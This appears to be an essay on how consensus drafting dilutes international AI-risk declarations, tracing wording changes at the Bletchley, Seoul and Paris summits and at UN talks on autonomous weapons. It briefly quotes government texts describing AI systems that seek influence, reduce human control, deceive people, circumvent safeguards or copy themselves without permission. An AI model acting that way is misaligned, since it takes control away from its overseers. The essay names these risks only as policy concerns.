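# Small coalitions and summits as a way to state AI risk plainly when consensus texts cannot

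## How consensus weakens a text, and four ways around it

Since 2023 governments have held a series of international meetings on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and most have ended with a declaration, a communiqué, a list of commitments, or a summary by the host. These texts are rarely legally binding, but they record what governments are prepared to say together in public, and later negotiators borrow their wording. Much of the argument over them concerns frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and the catastrophic risk it may carry. Catastrophic risk means the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass death or a lasting loss of human control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

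Texts that every government must accept tend to contain little about those dangers. Governments that wanted plainer wording have tried smaller or looser arrangements, from the summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 to the Paris Call of November 2026, a declaration on AI safety and security that a small group of governments and companies signed. Britain intends to continue the effort in the G20, the forum of large economies, in 2027. Each of these arrangements departs from a standard procedure, and the departures are hard to judge without knowing how that procedure works.

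### Drafting by consensus

Diplomats call the first version of a text the "zero draft", and it usually comes from a host, a chair or a sponsoring state. UNITAR, the United Nations training institute, advises drafters to build it from "agreed language", sentences that governments accepted in some earlier text, and to be ready to explain anything new. That advice is sensible, but it gives old wording an advantage and makes it harder to describe a danger that no earlier text described.

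Delegations then go through the draft passage by passage. The United Nations' *Drafting Resolutions*, a guide for people who run model conferences, describes the routine. The chair reads out a passage, and if nobody proposes a change, it is provisionally agreed. If delegates argue for too long, the chair puts the disputed words in square brackets and moves on. The second reading covers only the bracketed words. Some objectors give way at this stage, having seen how the rest of the text is shaping up or phoned their capital. Any words still in dispute stay in brackets for a third reading. A "clean text" is one with no brackets left. By strong convention, delegates don't reopen settled passages, though nobody fully commits to a part before seeing the whole.

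Negotiators can also weaken a sentence without deleting it. In a UN resolution, the opening paragraphs, or preamble, give reasons, and drafters tolerate some vagueness in them. The operative paragraphs that follow state what the conference has decided. Their verbs also differ in strength. "Requests" is neutral, "calls upon" is stronger, "urges" is stronger still, and "demands" hardly ever appears. A delegation that cannot remove a sentence can try to move it to the preamble or replace its verb with a milder one. Summit declarations follow a looser format, but negotiators can weaken them in the same ways.

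A text drafted by consensus is adopted only if no participant objects. InforMEA, a UN information portal on environmental treaties, defines consensus as adoption without a formal objection, with the presiding officer judging whether one exists. This is a little weaker than unanimity. As the United Nations explains in *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a state can dislike parts of a text, let it pass, and put its reservations on record afterwards. But if 192 members of the General Assembly agree and the 193rd asks for a vote, there is no consensus. The Assembly still adopts roughly 80% of its resolutions by consensus, because they are recommendations and a government that voted against one is less likely to carry it out.

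Suppose forty delegations want a sentence about AI causing mass death and one delegation doesn't. The forty cannot outvote it. They can drop the sentence, or hold out and perhaps lose the entire text, including the parts they worked hardest for. The objector would lose the text too, but it may not have wanted much of one, so that threat worries it less. The United Nations' *The Process of Negotiation* says that the possible wordings exclude any that even one participant finds unacceptable. It adds that committee members find it easy to insist on what they will not accept and hard to win support for something new. The forty can also trade a concession elsewhere for the sentence, offer the objector something unrelated, or look for a phrase that both sides can read their own way, which is how many vague sentences get written. Negotiators weaken or remove wording until every participant can live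 with it, a process called dilution.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The process usually happens behind closed doors, but one recent case, about AI in weapons rather than frontier models, is unusually well documented. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a UN arms treaty with 128 member states, which decide by consensus. In November 2026 they met in Geneva to settle whether to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

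Magnus Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording almost hour by hour. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all its operative parts were in square brackets, and "consider and formulate" had been added as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday afternoon, the text on the screen referred to a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. During the night, the majority gave up that phrase for "protocol", then accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol". It then settled for an instrument with only binding and non-binding "elements". At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected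 to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

Løvold clearly wanted a treaty, and his account of the closed meeting rests partly on what delegates told him, but the outcome is public. Jurist reports that an expert group now has two years to develop an instrument, and that governments put off deciding whether it will be binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided, Julien Thöni, defended this as a "significant step forward" and pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. He may well be right that the meeting could produce nothing stronger, but that limit is a weakness of deciding by consensus.

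A text from the same process two months earlier shows what kind of wording is cut first. On September 4, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged governments to keep provisions requiring autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Governments adopted the expert group's report early the next day. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) records that the report omitted all four properties, along with any mention of ethics or of how such weapons are designed. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), relaying the Washington Post, adds that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours on revisions on the final day and also struck out a requirement for humans to review targets that AI had picked. The report kept the general principle that compliance with international law requires human control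 and judgment, but not the properties that an inspector might have checked.

Bland wording is not always the result of dilution. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) examines AI texts that governments have agreed in many forums and finds that nearly all of them follow a sentence about opportunities with one about risks. A 2024 UN resolution, for example, warned that misuse of AI "could pose potential risks and challenges", hedging with both "could" and "potential". Natorski treats the pairing as a shared way of thinking about AI, and he also finds it in the Bletchley declaration, next to a much blunter phrase about catastrophic harm. Governments may therefore write mildly because they hold mild views, and an earlier draft or a witness is needed to show that a text was diluted.

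### The law of the least ambitious program

The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal described the general pattern in a 1980 book on fisheries management in the North-East Atlantic. Hovi and Sprinz restate and test his argument in a 2006 article, *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*. Underdal assumes that an international decision needs the consent of every state it is to apply to, that states judge a proposal by its expected consequences, and that each state cares only about its own gains and losses. If these assumptions hold, and if the parties consider a measure purely on its merits, they will adopt only "those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party".

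Underdal knew that a reluctant state sometimes changes its position because others persuade it, pay it or put pressure on it. In 1998 he added a more important qualification, that only a "pivotal" party, one the agreement cannot do without, has a real veto. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change entered into force although the United States had repudiated it. Hardly any state is indispensable to an AI text that aims to put a warning on paper, since the others can publish the warning by themselves. But if the text aims to change how companies build frontier models, the states where those companies work may be indispensable, whether or not those states sign.

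Hovi and Sprinz list several reasons why the law fails more often than people assume, one of which is that some bodies can vote. In 2013 Syria, Iran and North Korea objected to the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Within days supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3 with 23 abstentions, according to DIPublico's *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?* An invited summit has no such assembly to turn to. Even where voting is possible, governments tend to avoid it. In data on environmental regimes that Hovi and Sprinz reproduce, unanimity or consensus accounts for 47% of the formal decision rules but 79% of the rules that states use in practice.

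Underdal assumed that each state goes its own way if talks fail. When an earlier decision stays in force instead, the advantage can shift to the states that want to keep it. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have blocked the 1990 sanctions on Iraq, but once the sanctions existed, any permanent member could stop the others from lifting them. Most AI declarations are closer to Underdal's original case, because without agreement there is no text. Still, the habit of reusing agreed language gives a blunt phrase some weak protection once it is in a declaration, since a later objector has to explain why governments should retreat from it.

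The order in which proposals come up can also change the result. Take two members, one keen and one reluctant, who both prefer either of two plans to nothing. If the ambitious plan comes first, the reluctant member votes it down, knowing that the keen one will settle for the modest plan afterwards. If the modest plan comes first, the keen member can safely reject it, because the reluctant one will then accept the ambitious plan over nothing. Whoever controls the agenda can therefore change the result without changing anyone's preferences, which is a reason to ask who drafted the text and who chaired the talks. Lone objectors can also give way even when the rules let them hold out. Britain, the least ambitious party in the European talks on pollution from large power plants in the 1980s, did so after other members compensated its former partners and left it isolated.

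### Naím's magic number

If the least enthusiastic party sets the limit, one remedy is to choose the parties. Victor (2006), in *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change*, drew directly on Underdal to conclude that climate agreements needed fewer countries, with the membership tailored to the most important ones. Scholars already called such arrangements "minilateralism". *New Multilateralism* (2021) credits the political economist Miles Kahler with coining the term in 1992 and the journalist Moisés Naím with making it popular.

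Naím argued in *Minilateralism*, a 2009 essay for the magazine Foreign Policy, that instead of trying to get nearly 200 countries to agree, negotiators should invite the smallest number that could have the largest effect on a given problem. He pointed to the failures of larger talks. World trade talks had produced no global deal since 1994, and the last significant agreement on nuclear proliferation dated from 1995. The Kyoto Protocol had 184 ratifications, but the United States had not ratified it, and many of its members were missing their targets. Naím called the smallest useful number of countries the "magic number". He estimated it at about 20 for trade, since the G20 made up 85% of the world economy, and about 20 for climate, since the 20 largest polluters produced 75% of greenhouse gas emissions. For nuclear proliferation his estimate was 21, enough to include every nuclear power and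 some other concerned countries.

Naím expected excluded countries to call this undemocratic. He answered that gridlock was worse, and that the small group should leave its deal open to any country willing to follow its rules. This did not satisfy critics, and Opinio Juris' *Debating “Minilateralism”* (2009) criticized the debate for all but ignoring questions of law and norms. A more immediate problem is that Naím chose countries by their influence and wrote as if the most influential ones would agree more easily on their own. That depends on whether the least enthusiastic country is among them.

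### Which veto each route removes

For AI texts, a minilateral coalition is a small group of states that acts without waiting for the rest. Its members may be chosen for their influence, as Naím wanted, or for their shared aims. Governments have used four methods to produce a text from such a group, or from a larger one that would otherwise stall.

The small summit is the oldest of the four ways. The host chooses which states to invite, and the others cannot object to anything. Each invited state keeps a veto, so the outcome depends mostly on the guest list. When France invited the leaders of five leading economies to Rambouillet in the 1970s, the idea was to have no more people than would fit in the château's library. Keeping the meetings small then proved impossible, according to a commentary in the Taipei Times (2007). Writing about the later era in *The G20 is a Sad Sign of Our Uncooperative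 World*, Naím observed that every added seat and interest had left less room for consensus.

With optional signature, the sponsors fix a text and others choose whether to sign it. Those who refuse can keep their names off the text but can't change its wording. China, Israel, Russia and the United States all declined to sign the declaration of a 2026 summit in Spain on military AI, as CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports, but none of them could delete anything from it by refusing. A potential signatory can still have an effective veto if the sponsors badly want its signature, because they will soften the draft to get it before they fix the text.

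AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, can form a network and agree among themselves on methods or findings. *New Multilateralism* lists "trans-governmental" cooperation, in which agencies deal with each other directly, among the marks of newer diplomacy. In a network of institutes, foreign ministries lose their line-by-line veto over the technical wording, and countries without an institute have no say. The member institutes keep their vetoes, however, and each still answers to a government that can instruct it or shut it down. Testers can also say how to measure a danger, but they have much less standing to say what governments must do about it.

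Last, a chair can publish a statement on the chair's own authority. Chairs often write compromises during ordinary talks, and the United Nations calls the result a "constructed fix", but the parties still have to accept it. A chair's statement doesn't need their acceptance, so no participant can strike a line. But because no participant has agreed to it, a government that dislikes the statement can dismiss it as the chair's opinion. Chairs show restraint mostly because they want the participants to return the next year.

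These routes mix freely. A host can hold a small summit and then open its text for signature.

### Ten states and one scale

A made-up example with ten states, A to J, shows the benefits and drawbacks of the routes. Wording about AI risk ranges in strength from 1 to 10. At strength 2 a text mentions "challenges"; at 6 it refers openly to mass death and loss of control; at 8 it also obliges somebody to act. Each state has a ceiling, the strongest wording it will accept. The ceilings are 2 for A, 3 for B, 5 for C, 6 for D and E, 7 for F, 8 for G and H, and 9 for I and J. The states also differ in importance, because A hosts 60% of frontier AI development, B 25%, C 1%, and the other seven 2% each.

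| Strength of text | Signers | Number | Share of frontier AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A to J | 10 | 100% |
| 3 | B to J | 9 | 40% |
| 5 | C to J | 8 | 15% |
| 6 | D to J | 7 | 14% |
| 8 | G to J | 4 | 8% |

If all ten states must agree, the text has strength 2, as Underdal would predict. If signing is optional, the sponsors can choose strength 6 and keep seven of the ten states, but those seven host only 14% of development. Going from 6 to 8 loses three more signers but only six more percentage points of development, because A and B, which host nearly all of it, have already declined to sign at 6.

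Naím's method selects a different group, the smallest number of states with the largest effect. Here that is A and B, which together account for 85% of development. They will agree on a text of strength 2, which is as weak as the text from all ten states. Choosing members for their willingness produces a blunt text but leaves out A and B, the states whose companies it is mostly about. A group can have both a blunt text and one of those states only if A or B accepts stronger wording.

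A real state may have a floor as well as a ceiling. Suppose J refuses anything weaker than 4 because it thinks a feeble text is worse than none. Then no wording can satisfy all ten, and if the sponsors publish at strength 2 anyway, J's name is missing. Someone who saw only the list of signatures would count J among the skeptics, when J wanted the strongest text of all. Or B might accept the risk wording but refuse to sign because of a clause on trade or the role of the UN. So readers can't tell from a refusal alone, such as those of the United States and the United Kingdom at Paris in February 2025, which way a government wanted the text to move.

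### What to ask of a text

Comparing real cases requires assessing candor, breadth and legitimacy, not just counting signatures. Candor is how directly a text names severe harms and their causes and assigns the work of dealing with them. Breadth is how many states signed and how much of the world's population and frontier AI development they cover. Legitimacy is the grounds on which people who had no part in a text should accept it, such as fair representation, expertise or good results. Six questions help assess these criteria.

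- Who drafted it? The first draft and the agenda shape the outcome before anyone objects.
- How did the participants adopt it: by consensus, by signature, by agreement among agencies, or on a chair's word alone?
- Who signed, and how much of frontier AI development do the signers host?
- Who stayed out, and what reason did they give? The stated reason may not be the real one, but without it a refusal is nearly unreadable.
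- Does the text name catastrophic harm or loss of control, in those words or equally plain ones?
- Does it give anyone a duty? A government that "recognizes the need to address risks" has promised nothing. A company that undertakes to test each model before release has made a promise it can break.

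## Bletchley Park and Seoul, 2023 and 2024: invited summits that named catastrophic harm

In June 2023 Britain announced a summit on AI safety, which it held at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. A week before the summit, Rishi Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, quoted a sentence that hundreds of AI experts had endorsed earlier that year, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He said that nobody needed to lose sleep over this yet and that some experts thought it would never happen. But he wanted governments at the summit to agree on "the first ever international statement" about the nature of the risks. He also said that Britain would not rush to regulate.

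### A short guest list and two kinds of risk

The UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), describes a meeting limited to about 100 people and two kinds of risk: misuse, such as using a model to prepare a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems. It says that misinformation, bias and mass automation were left to other international bodies and each country's own policies, and that this was not meant to play them down.

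The final guest list, also titled *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 27 governments besides Britain's, seven international organizations, 46 entries under academia and civil society, and 40 companies and industry bodies. That is small for a world meeting, but more governments than any of Naím's "magic numbers". The list also includes Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and the Philippines, which had little influence in frontier AI.

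China was the most disputed guest. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) recounts that Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to ask him to reconsider the invitation and work with allies instead. Sunak replied that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage every leading AI power. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology. Britain had also invited the United States, so the guest list included the two biggest AI powers, either of which could have refused to sign.

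### From "dangerous" to "harmful"

Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, reported for Bloomberg that a draft dated October 16 already included the word "catastrophic". Attendees had received the draft, and officials hoped to settle the wording by October 25, a week before the summit opened. The final text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), differs from that draft in several places.

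| Draft of October 16 | Final declaration |
|---|---|
| "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| harm from "the most dangerous capabilities" | harm from "the most significant capabilities" |
| AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous" | "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" |

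Even the best-known example of a plain-spoken AI text was somewhat diluted. The headline phrase survived, and "serious" is if anything slightly stronger than "significant", but "dangerous" disappeared from every passage that Bloomberg had quoted. The draft's most alarming idea, that an AI system might try to gain influence at people's expense, became a phrase that only specialists would recognize. The draft had also ranked misuse and loss of control as the most significant risks at the frontier, whereas the final text says that "substantial risks may arise" from them. It is unclear which governments asked for these changes, and Britain may have made some itself.

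The remaining text was still unusually direct for a diplomatic document. Its central sentence says there is "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable AI models. The signatories singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern and admitted that nobody fully understands what these models can do.

### What the signatories undertook at Bletchley

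Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the declaration, as did the European Union. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak said that every nation represented had signed. Chile signed although it was not on the published guest list. New Zealand was on the list but did not join until October 2024.

The declaration requires very little of these governments. On frontier risks they "resolve to intensify and sustain our cooperation" to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times in total. Each government is to build its own risk-based policies, which may differ according to national circumstances. Together they are to support a network of scientific research, and they look forward to meeting again in 2024.

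The signatories affirm that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for making their systems safe, including by testing them. They also "encourage" developers to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce harmful capabilities. Although the text describes the harm plainly, it does not require any government to pass a law or any company to test its systems.

The Lowy Institute's *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit* dismissed the outcome as "commonplace platitudes". Fortune (2023) called the declaration a good snapshot of how 28 countries and the EU then understood the promises and risks of AI. Fortune's description seems fairer, because a sentence about catastrophic harm that both Washington and Beijing accepted wasn't commonplace in 2023. The sentence also gave later drafters some agreed language to borrow.

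The summit's most practical promise came outside the declaration, when Sunak announced on the second day that like-minded governments and AI companies would work together to test new models before release. Britain also issued its own account of the meeting, the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Reports conflict on whether China attended that day. According to Quartz, it did not, and Britain described the participants as a small group of countries "with shared values". But Hall and Ray (2023), in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, wrote that Wu had been present at the closed leaders' meetings, although nobody acknowledged it publicly at the time.

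Four major developers had agreed to let Britain's new AI Safety Institute test their models. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given it access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

### Complaints about the guest list

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organizations told Sunak in an open letter that the event was "a missed opportunity". The campaign group Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group coordinated the letter. In their announcement, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Connected by Data, 2023), they complained that Britain had marginalized the workers and communities most affected by AI while a few corporations sought to shape the rules. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'*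 lists Amnesty International and the main American, European and global union federations among the signatories. The signatories cited harms that were already happening, such as an algorithm firing someone or a lender profiling an applicant by postcode.

Sebastián Lehuedé, a researcher at Cambridge, also objected to the choice of countries. He argued that representation had never been a goal of the summit, and that "misuse" and "loss of control" meant little to people already living with the harms of AI. He gave the example of Cerrillos, a working-class district of Santiago, Chile, where residents were fighting a planned Google data center that would have used 169 liters of water a second during a severe drought. Chile signed the declaration, but the text does not mention data centers or water.

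Hall and Ray were friendlier to the summit and credited Britain with including eight low- and middle-income countries. But they found the rest of the list crowded with American and European research institutions, many funded by large technology companies. Britain gave some non-government participants a month's notice or less, while visas took three weeks on average. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that 20 of the 40 industry bodies attending had their headquarters in the United States.

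The organizers had given their reasons before the open letter appeared. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, wrote in early October that the small venue and the need for a focused discussion meant "very tough decisions about invitations". UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023) reports that Clifford also argued companies would be there for scrutiny, because they were building the potentially dangerous systems. In the introduction to the summit, officials added that other forums already dealt with present-day harms. They pointed to a ministerial roundtable with civil society and to four official pre-summit events hosted by bodies such as the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute.

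This is a decent case for a short list, but a weaker one for the names on it. Clifford had said that only companies building the most powerful models would come, but the final list also included Sony, Salesforce and the trade association techUK. It included no trade unions. Some critics of the industry were on the list, including the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Mozilla Foundation, even though Mozilla had signed the open letter.

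### Seoul: leaders, ministers and companies

South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit together on May 21 and 22, 2024. It produced separate texts for leaders, ministers and companies.

Sunak and President Yoon Suk Yeol chaired a virtual session for leaders on the first day. Ten countries and the EU joined the resulting *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024): Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The wording is mild, even though these are mostly rich democracies and close partners. The leaders wrote of a "broad range of risks" and treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals", but they did not use the words "severe" or "catastrophic" or mention weapons or human control. An annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science*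 (2024), laid the groundwork for a network of AI safety institutes.

Ministers from a wider group met the next day and produced the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which 27 countries and the EU joined. Compared with Bletchley, Mexico and New Zealand were new, and Brazil, China and Ireland were missing. China had attended in person and taken part in that day's discussion of AI safety. Announcing the result in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the British government said it looked forward to continued engagement with China but did not explain why China had not signed.

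The ministers replaced "catastrophic" with "severe", but they were much more specific about what might go wrong. They said severe risks could come from a model that gives meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons. Such risks could also come from a model with the ability or tendency "to evade human oversight", whether by getting around safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without human permission. Their statement is far closer to the British draft of October 2023 than to the final Bletchley text.

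AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains the full text of the companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies agreed to it at first. The British government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* emphasized that they included China's Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, alongside Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. More organizations had joined by February 2025, according to the government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

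Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework must set thresholds, the levels of risk that the company would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards. The company must explain how it chose the thresholds and check how close its models are to them. If it cannot keep the risk below a threshold, it has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

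| Text | Who joined | Plainest wording on risk | Firmest undertaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, with the US and China | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Governments will cooperate and "as appropriate act" |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU, without China | "broad range of risks" | Leaders will "strive to promote cooperation" on safety research |
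| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Models that help with chemical or biological weapons or "evade human oversight" | Governments "plan to collaborate" on thresholds for severe risk |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, one of them Chinese | "severe risks" that would be "intolerable" | Companies will not build or release a model if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds |

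### What became of the thresholds

The companies' promise is the only one in the table that somebody could clearly break, but it has large gaps. It is voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". A company can set them high to leave itself more freedom, and it can change its approach later if it publishes its reasons. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments but said they would "obviously" need regulation alongside them.

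Some companies did publish what they had promised. By March 2025 METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had added nine more company policies to an earlier comparison and noted that IBM and Samsung had produced similar documents in response to the Seoul summit. It checked the policies for capability thresholds, security for model weights, limits on deployment and conditions for halting it. With these documents, outsiders can at least judge a company against its own commitments.

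Governments made a parallel promise in the ministerial statement. They planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds at which risks become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the French summit. The British announcement described this more firmly, as an agreement "to develop shared risk thresholds". It is unclear what came of the plan. The ministers did not assign the drafting to a particular body or say what would count as a finished proposal, so there was no obvious place to look for results and no single government responsible for producing them.

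### Why the wording was blunt

At Seoul, the smallest group of governments produced the mildest text, which is evidence against crediting Bletchley's plain wording to its short guest list. All ten countries in that group joined the ministerial statement a day later, with its passages on deception and self-copying AI, so none of them can have objected to such wording in principle. The texts differed mostly because the leaders' session covered innovation and inclusivity as well as the follow-up to Bletchley, while safety was a main subject for the ministers. Leaders may also have been happy to leave the details to ministers, which makes the two texts harder to compare, but a small group alone was clearly not enough to produce plain wording.

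China's absence may also have allowed the ministers to be more specific than the Bletchley signatories. But China had accepted the word "catastrophic" six months earlier, and its reasons for not joining the Seoul text are unknown. Brazil and Ireland were absent too, so it is risky to infer a preference about wording from any one country's absence.

The narrow agenda explains more. Hall and Ray suspected that 27 countries found it easier to agree on distant risks than on disinformation, copyright or threats to democracy, where governments and companies have sharply different interests. Governments that disagree about rules for online speech can still agree that nobody should use AI to build a biological weapon. Hall and Ray meant this as a criticism, but a narrow agenda is also a sensible way to get a warning into writing.

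The direct evidence is strongest for the host's preparation. Britain's representatives began talking to other countries in early September, the draft with "catastrophic" in it was circulating by mid-October, and the declaration came out on the summit's first day. Anyone who disliked the word had to ask for its removal. Holding a small invited meeting probably helped here, because Britain as host could decide the subject, circulate its own draft and send other concerns to other forums. A country sponsoring a UN General Assembly resolution can also write the first draft, but has much less power to keep other subjects out.

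The timing also helped. Hall and Ray observed that public discussion had moved sharply toward catastrophic risk since the release of ChatGPT, partly because of American technology companies' influence. Sunak used those companies' own warnings as a reason for governments to act, and governments that signed the declaration were repeating what the industry had already said about itself. President Biden had also issued an executive order on AI two days before the summit.

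Finally, the warning didn't require any signatory to act. If governments judge a text by its consequences, as Underdal assumed, that made it easy to accept. This can't be the whole explanation, since the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on AI was not binding either, yet its warning was much milder. But it is consistent with what governments did at the two summits. They were willing to describe AI that could cause a catastrophe or escape human oversight, but the ministers at Seoul did not say how much of that risk was too much. They stated an "ambition" to develop proposals and left the companies to set their own limits.

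## Paris, February 2025: a broad declaration and two refusals

France and India co-chaired the next summit, which met in Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025. The French organizers dropped "safety" from the name and called it the AI Action Summit. "Action" largely meant adoption, according to Laura Caroli's analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, *France's AI Action Summit*. The main themes were investment, culture, the environment and wider access to AI, including in poorer countries. Britain had limited its summit to about 100 people, while France had more than 1,000, from more than 100 countries. Caroli points out that the larger gathering made consensus much harder, though it helped France attract money. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI.

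Catastrophic risk had little place in the official program. Transformer's *Leaked* reported that Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had recently dismissed such risks as "science fiction". Banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of Bletchley, had just come out, but the organizers left it to a side event. Caroli found that many companies had published the safety frameworks they promised at Seoul, but none presented theirs at the summit itself. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that participants hastily arranged sessions on security threats and company frameworks in hotels around the city.

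### One risk in six paragraphs

The summit's main text was the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, or Paris statement. It has six numbered paragraphs and 799 words, by columnist Parmy Olson's count in *Paris Summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*. The signatories set out six priorities: wider access to AI; systems that are "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"; innovation without market concentration; good outcomes for workers; sustainability; and better international coordination.

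The words "safe" and "safety" appear six times, but never with a description of what might go wrong. Only the fifth paragraph is mainly about safety. In it the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". They then promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity", meaning the reliability of news and other public information. The word "risk" appears nowhere else in any form. Britain had left this risk, the only one the signatories named, off the Bletchley agenda.

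The Paris statement does not repeat Bletchley's warning of "catastrophic" harm. It does not mention misuse, loss of control, biological weapons or frontier AI as a category. It also omits any reference to the safety report, the AI safety institutes or the thresholds for severe risk that ministers had discussed at Seoul. A footnote limits the whole text to civil uses of AI, as at the earlier summits.

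The statement does contain some commitments on other subjects. The firmest is a platform for "public interest AI" to support shared data, open tools and training. It had already started, with nine "founding members": Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* (2025) describes a partnership called Current AI, backed by many of the same governments, with $400 million in initial funding. On energy, the signatories welcomed an observatory at the International Energy Agency. On jobs, they recognized "the need to enhance our shared knowledge" and proposed a network of observatories to do so. They also reaffirmed a commitment to start a dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel, both of which the UN General Assembly had already agreed to. The statement contains no new duty for companies, and the governments promised nothing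 specific about the most capable models.

### A draft that barely moved after January

An early draft of the declaration was a little firmer. Hersey (2025), in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*, compared the final version with that draft, which the news service MLex had obtained. In the draft, governments "committed to a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul, but in the final version they only "note" those commitments. The drafters also removed a mention of the work of the network of AI safety institutes.

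Both changes were complete by January 30, the date of the draft that Transformer published in full. That draft and the final text match almost word for word. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) reproduces a version dated February 7 with one sentence changed, so that governments had "worked towards a mapping" of existing AI governance. In the January draft and the final text, they instead take note of discussions in international forums.

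The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that all member states had voted to endorse the text by the evening of February 6, four days before the summit opened. Reopening it once the leaders arrived would have been awkward, so most governments could either sign or stay out. That makes Paris closer to an optional-signature process than to a consensus meeting, even though the drafters had spent weeks seeking wording that as many countries as possible would accept.

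It isn't known who removed the monitoring promise. American diplomats may have asked for changes after Donald Trump returned to office on January 20, which was at most ten days before the leaked draft. But Axios reported that the Biden administration had contributed to the drafting, and the French organizers had their own reasons for wanting a mild text. Bouverot thought there was "no evidence" for catastrophic risks. The Paris drafters had not used the word "catastrophic", which had appeared in Britain's draft for Bletchley, so no government had to object to it.

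### Fifty-eight countries

Reports differ on how many countries signed. The official list, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), has 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The French presidency's own *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025) has the same 58 countries. An English version of the presidency's press release, the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), also numbers its countries to 58, but it lists Estonia twice and omits Cambodia, which leaves 57. It also lists 15 organizations, including the UN, the OECD and the AI company Hugging Face.

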